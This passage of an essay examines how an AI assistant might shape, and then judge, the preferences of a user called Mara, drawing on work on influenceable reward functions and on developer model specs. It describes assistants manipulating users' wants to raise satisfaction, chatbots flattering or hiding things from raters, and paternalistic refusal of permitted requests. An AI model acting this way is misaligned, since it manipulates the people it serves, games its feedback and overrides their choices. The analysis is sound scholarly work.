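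These limits fail to protect people who insist on help that really is harming them. The heir may listen politely to every warning and still let his staff choose his lunch for the rest of his life. It would be easy to stop him if we knew that help was harming him, but the official thought she knew the same about the disabled man.

Little that is distinctive of the adaptive-preference argument remains. The assistant would have the same reason to warn Mara's neighbour, who has never had any help, and Mara's ten years of comfort matter only as evidence of what help does to her. Sen and Nussbaum would not wait for deprived people to complain before asking how they live, and this part of their case still applies, because a comfortable person may not complain either, even if help is harming her. So the assistant has a reason to ask Mara now and then how things are with her brother, although she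 seems content, and to tell her if it sees her losing touch with him.

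## An AI that judges requests it helped to form

The official who rules on the disabled man's bedtime did nothing to create his wish to stay up, and she learns of it from a form. Mara's assistant would also decide whether her request counts, but its ten years of help may have shaped that request, and its own records are the main evidence of what she wants.

Parents and butlers have sometimes filled all these roles too. But a developer can also train an AI on how millions of people respond to it, which may make it better at producing whatever response the developer counts as success. If that response is user satisfaction, the AI can produce it by changing what users want, even if nobody intended this.

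### How help and refusal can each seem to prove themselves right

Suppose the assistant starts by answering some of the messages from Mara's brother. She then gets less practice at judging his moods and finds the remaining messages more of an effort, so she asks the assistant to take some of those too. It records this as a preference, and next time it offers before she asks. She accepts because that takes one tap. People often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report that this happens most when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Mara may have had no strong preference about who answered a message about parking. She now has even less practice, and she makes the next request more readily.

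If she hands over a fifth of her remaining decisions each year, after five years she will be making about a third of the decisions she started with, though she never asked for so large a change at once. The records will show a customer who asks for a little more help every year and never complains. They would look the same if she had discovered that she is happier without this work. The experiments on AI assistance provide much stronger evidence that less practice leads to worse performance than that worse performance leads to more requests.

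Refusing requests can also lead to more refusals. Suppose the assistant turns Mara down for her own good. She asks again in the spring and in the summer, gets the same answer, and stops asking. Because the requests have ended, the assistant concludes that she has learned to manage, and it becomes more willing to refuse the next request.

She may indeed have learned to manage. Or she may have stopped visiting her brother and, like Elster's fox, decided that she never much wanted what she had lost. In that case, the assistant's attempt to protect her from a badly formed preference would have given her a kind of preference that her comfort never did.

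Silence is therefore poor evidence that a refusal was right. Suppose 95 per cent of the people the assistant rightly refuses stop asking within three months, and so do 90 per cent of those it wrongly refuses. If the assistant was 50 per cent sure it had been right to refuse Mara, three months of silence from her should make it only about 51 per cent sure.

So whichever way the assistant first decides, its records will tend to support the decision. To find out whether it was right, it needs evidence from outside Mara's requests, such as how often she sees her brother and whether he thinks they have drifted apart. A company could also randomly assign consenting users to get more or less help and compare their lives several years later. The trial would show how the help had affected them, though people might still disagree about which group was living better.

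### Whose ratings should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem formally. In its example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant has to choose between her earlier instruction and her new request. If its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it could also soothe her worries about her health until she eats burgers without guilt and is truly satisfied.

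The standard mathematical model of such a system gives it a single, fixed reward function, which scores how good each action is. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. A state of mind includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates things, and the AI's actions can change it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best under the reward functions of all the states of mind she could reach.

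The invented ratings used earlier to explain von Weizsäcker's theory can serve as an example. If Mara is used to little help, she rates little help at 6, help with letters and money at 7, and help with everything at 3. Once she is used to help with letters and money, her ratings are 4, 6 and 7, and once she is used to having everything done, they are 2, 5 and 8. Let *R*(*a*, θ) be her rating of arrangement *a* in state of mind θ. She starts at θ₀, used to little help, and each year's arrangement determines what she is used to by the next. The assistant could add up her ratings over *n* years in at least three ways:

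- Earlier preferences: *R*(*a*₁, θ₀) + *R*(*a*₂, θ₀) + … + *R*(*a*ₙ, θ₀)
- Current preferences: *R*(*a*₁, θ₀) + *R*(*a*₂, θ₁) + … + *R*(*a*ₙ, θₙ₋₁)
- Later preferences: *R*(*a*₁, θₙ) + *R*(*a*₂, θₙ) + … + *R*(*a*ₙ, θₙ)

The table gives the totals for four plans that the assistant might have followed over the ten years.

| Plan | Earlier | Current | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little help throughout | 60 | 60 | 60 |
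| Letters and money throughout | 70 | 61 | 60 |
| Letters and money for a year, then everything | 34 | 78 | 77 |
| Everything throughout | 30 | 75 | 80 |

Each way of counting Mara's preferences leads to a different plan. If her preferences from ten years ago are the standard, the assistant should handle her letters and money and refuse to do more, however often she asks. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", because a person who has legitimately changed her mind cannot get the system to follow her new preferences. The result also depends on the starting date. If that date is today, the "earlier" Mara is already used to help with letters and money, and under the same rule the assistant should take over her friendships.

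Acting on a person's earlier preferences can also lead them into a life they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be miserable as one. An AI that follows his original ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it after he has come to hate it.

Counting current preferences seems fairer, since each year's Mara judges the year she is living through. But it rewards the assistant for changing her. Mara would have rated full help from the start a 3 in the first year. A year of help with only letters and money avoids that low rating and gets her used to being helped, so that she then welcomes the rest. An assistant that planned ahead would have written her letters partly to bring about this change. Carroll and colleagues think systems that recommend videos or posts come close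 to this rule when their developers train them to maximize clicks over time.

If Mara's later preferences count, the assistant can skip the gentle first year and take over everything at once, because she will approve when she looks back. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering its raters or hiding things from them.

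The last two columns depend on adding or comparing ratings made in different states of mind, which von Weizsäcker thinks is impossible. If he is right, those totals are meaningless, and the assistant can use only one of its three ways of choosing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their examples depend on the numbers they picked. The examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

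Making the assistant short-sighted does not solve the problem either. An assistant that looks only one year ahead chooses help with letters and money in the first year and with everything in the second, so it reaches the same outcome without planning to. A short horizon does rule out some kinds of influence, because the system has no time to benefit from them, but it can also hide later harm, as when a misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust over time. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case with two states of mind and no way back from the second. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than the best she could have without it, a system that counts current preferences will always have an incentive to cause the change, provided it looks far enough ahead.

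They compare eight rules. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI. For Mara, this gives the same answer as counting her earlier preferences if she would have stayed used to little help, but with her income she might well have hired a secretary. A stricter rule forbids the AI to change her preferences at all, and under that rule the AI could hardly have written her letters. Another rule treats one state of mind as the right one, so somebody has to decide which one it is.

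The most cautious rule, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no AI in every state of mind they could reach. In Mara's case, help with letters and money passes, but both plans that end in full help fail, because when she is used to little help she would rather have no assistant than one that does everything. Preferences she last held ten years ago can therefore rule out a plan. In many situations, the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

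Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence we would welcome can produce the same numbers. A man might dread physiotherapy, get used to it, and end up glad that somebody kept him going. His ratings could match Mara's exactly, so her ratings cannot show whether ten years of help spoiled her or did her good.

The model includes only one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to a population whose values drift and whose members influence one another. This matters for Mara because the harm she risks depends partly on other people's customs. Her brother may feel cheated today if software decides when she visits. If everyone's assistant did the same, he might not mind, and the assistants would have changed the standard as well as the preference.

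### Other things an assistant could follow

One response is to follow what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the objective for a powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what we would choose if we knew more, thought faster, had longer to grow up together and were "more the people we wished we were". It would make this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

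An older page on LessWrong illustrates the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would not help him by handing him box A. Mara may be making the same mistake if she expects to keep her friends under the arrangement but would in fact lose them. But if she knows the risk and prefers her free evenings, the assistant may have no mistake to correct. Being more the person she wishes she were might not help either, since she may wish she never worried about her family.

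Yudkowsky's proposal is meant for humanity, so it might not settle a question as small as Mara's, unless people turned out to converge on letting each other run their own friendships. Idealized humanity would set the standard, but nobody can consult it, so in practice the answer would depend on the AI's prediction and on whoever chose how the idealizing works.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. They accept that an AI could follow what a person would want if she knew more or thought harder, but they think this leaves out people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, since the adapted preferences are no better informed than the old ones. They propose that an AI follow the standards of its social role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a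 good assistant.

On their account, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed one without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change through reflection or even drift, but does not manipulate them. It also respects other people's preferences. Mara's assistant would tell her what it knew about the risks, mention that her brother might mind, and probably do as she asked.

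Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. If Mara has always said that family comes first, a suspicious assistant could appeal to that value to refuse her request. Whether it may do so depends on the detailed standards, which they want everyone with a stake to negotiate. Mara, her brother and the company would each be one voice among many. That seems reasonable for a rule against deceiving her brother, but it is less clear why strangers should negotiate how much of her own life Mara may delegate.

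Kanwal and Tran give the assistant a more active role. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and her most general values. Mara's wish to escape a tedious phone call belongs to the top layer, and her idea of herself as a sister belongs to a deeper one. Because AI inevitably affects all the layers, Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop. The changes should be coherent, based on good information and free of manipulation. The person should also endorse them on reflection and have more power to act as a result.

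An assistant built this way would pay less attention to Mara's latest request than to the direction of the past ten years. It might grant the request while watching whether she could still take the decisions back. But the conditions can conflict. She might endorse the arrangement after careful thought and still lose power because of it, and somebody would have to decide which condition mattered more. Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences helps to form them. If the assistant asks Mara whether she is worried about losing touch with her brother, she may start to worry because it asked. Her answer is therefore not simply a measure of what she felt before the question, though this is no reason for the assistant to keep quiet about a real danger.

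In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They see that this could become paternalistic, so they insist that users and communities choose the goals. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may choose one that holds them to their long-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the aims.

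Under this proposal, the assistant would refuse Mara only if she had chosen one that refuses, much as the student might tell her assistant in September not to write her essays. This respects Mara's authority better than the other proposals do. But she would make the choice with her current tastes, and someone shaped by comfort may well choose the obedient assistant. Anyone who distrusts her request will also distrust that choice.

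*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* measures what an arrangement adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. At certain critical thresholds, a gain of one kind cannot make up for a loss of another. If the assistant gave Mara 300 free evenings but left her unable to keep a friend, the evenings might not make up for that loss. The theory values products, firms and policies, and it leaves the thresholds and the procedure for choosing them to later work. It would be more useful to a regulator deciding whether such assistants benefit their customers than to an assistant deciding how to answer Mara.

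### What developers tell their assistants

Companies that build assistants have also written standards. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic warns that the models may not always meet its standards.

Under the constitution, Claude should not encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

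Users also have the right to make decisions about their own lives. When Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should still respect her wishes. Anthropic wants Claude to consider her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It also regards failing to help as a real loss, though one that is sometimes justified.

These rules most naturally mean that Claude should tell Mara its worry and then help. But they do not specify how much evidence Claude needs before it may infer that her reliance is bad for her, and a model that distrusted comfort might treat ten years of comfort as enough. The appeal to reflection has the same weakness as Bruckner's test, because a decade of help has shaped the tastes Mara would reflect with. She might also reflect in conversation with the assistant.

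In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, citing human autonomy and intellectual freedom. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it described the framework as prioritizing user and developer control within clear limits.

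A model that followed this reasoning could not refuse Mara merely because it had its own view of a good life. It could still refuse her if the firm that built her assistant told it to, since that firm is also part of the chain of command. To avoid complaints from relatives, the firm might tell the model not to make family decisions for anyone.

Under both sets of rules, a company decides how much reliance is too much, and the same company may earn more when people rely on it. Anthropic says that commercial success is central to its mission. Carroll and colleagues expect economic pressure to conflict with users' wellbeing, and here it would favour the loop in which help leads to more help. A company may lose customers if its assistant doubts their requests, whereas an official's employer saves money when she doubts claimants. Mara is therefore more likely to meet an assistant that never mentions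 reliance than one that refuses her.

### A judge that makes fewer mistakes

A superintelligent assistant, one that reasons far better than any human, might be able to tell which requests are misformed. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time and that, as before, 2,000 of every 10,000 requests are misformed. It would flag 1,980 of those and only 80 of the 8,000 sound ones. A flagged request would then have about a 96 per cent chance of being misformed, well above the 71 per cent needed to justify refusal under the earlier figures for benefit and harm. The assistant would no longer be refusing mostly the wrong people.

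The AI should also be harder to mislead by omission, because it would notice that Mara had stopped seeing her brother even if she didn't mention it. It might rarely need to refuse anyone. For example, if it could work out that she dreads the visits only because he always brings up their mother's will, it could suggest a way to settle that.

But "misformed" partly means that granting the request would do more harm than good. A superintelligence might predict exactly how many friends Mara would lose and how well she would play the cello. Someone would still have to judge whether that life was worse than one with more friends and less music, and a critic of comfort and a monk might read the same forecast and disagree. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible ratings and how they change, yet every rule they examine still has a serious fault. They conclude that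 the difficulty arises because preferences change, and that it would remain even without uncertainty about those preferences.

If there are objective facts about the good life, a superintelligence might discover them, as it might discover a proof. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while there is no agreed way to check a claim about how much Mara should see of her friends. If the assistant made such a claim, we could not easily tell whether it had found a truth or was repeating something from its training.

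The assistant's forecasts about her would also be hard to use as evidence. If it predicts that in five years she will be glad it refused her, it may be right, but an assistant that understands her so well could probably also have made her glad it agreed. The better an assistant is at influencing people, the less their later feelings prove when they match its predictions.

Greater accuracy does even less to give the assistant authority. Groll's point was that Bob's doctor must not operate even though she was correct that the feeding tube would be good for him. She would have no more right to overrule him if she had been correct about every patient for thirty years, though he would have more reason to listen to her.

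People hand decisions to better judges, as when an investor lets a fund manager choose her shares. Mara could do the same by telling the assistant to refuse her whenever it is sure she would regret the help. A long record of being right would be a good reason to give it that power. She would need a way to take the power back, and someone other than the assistant to check that its record was accurate.
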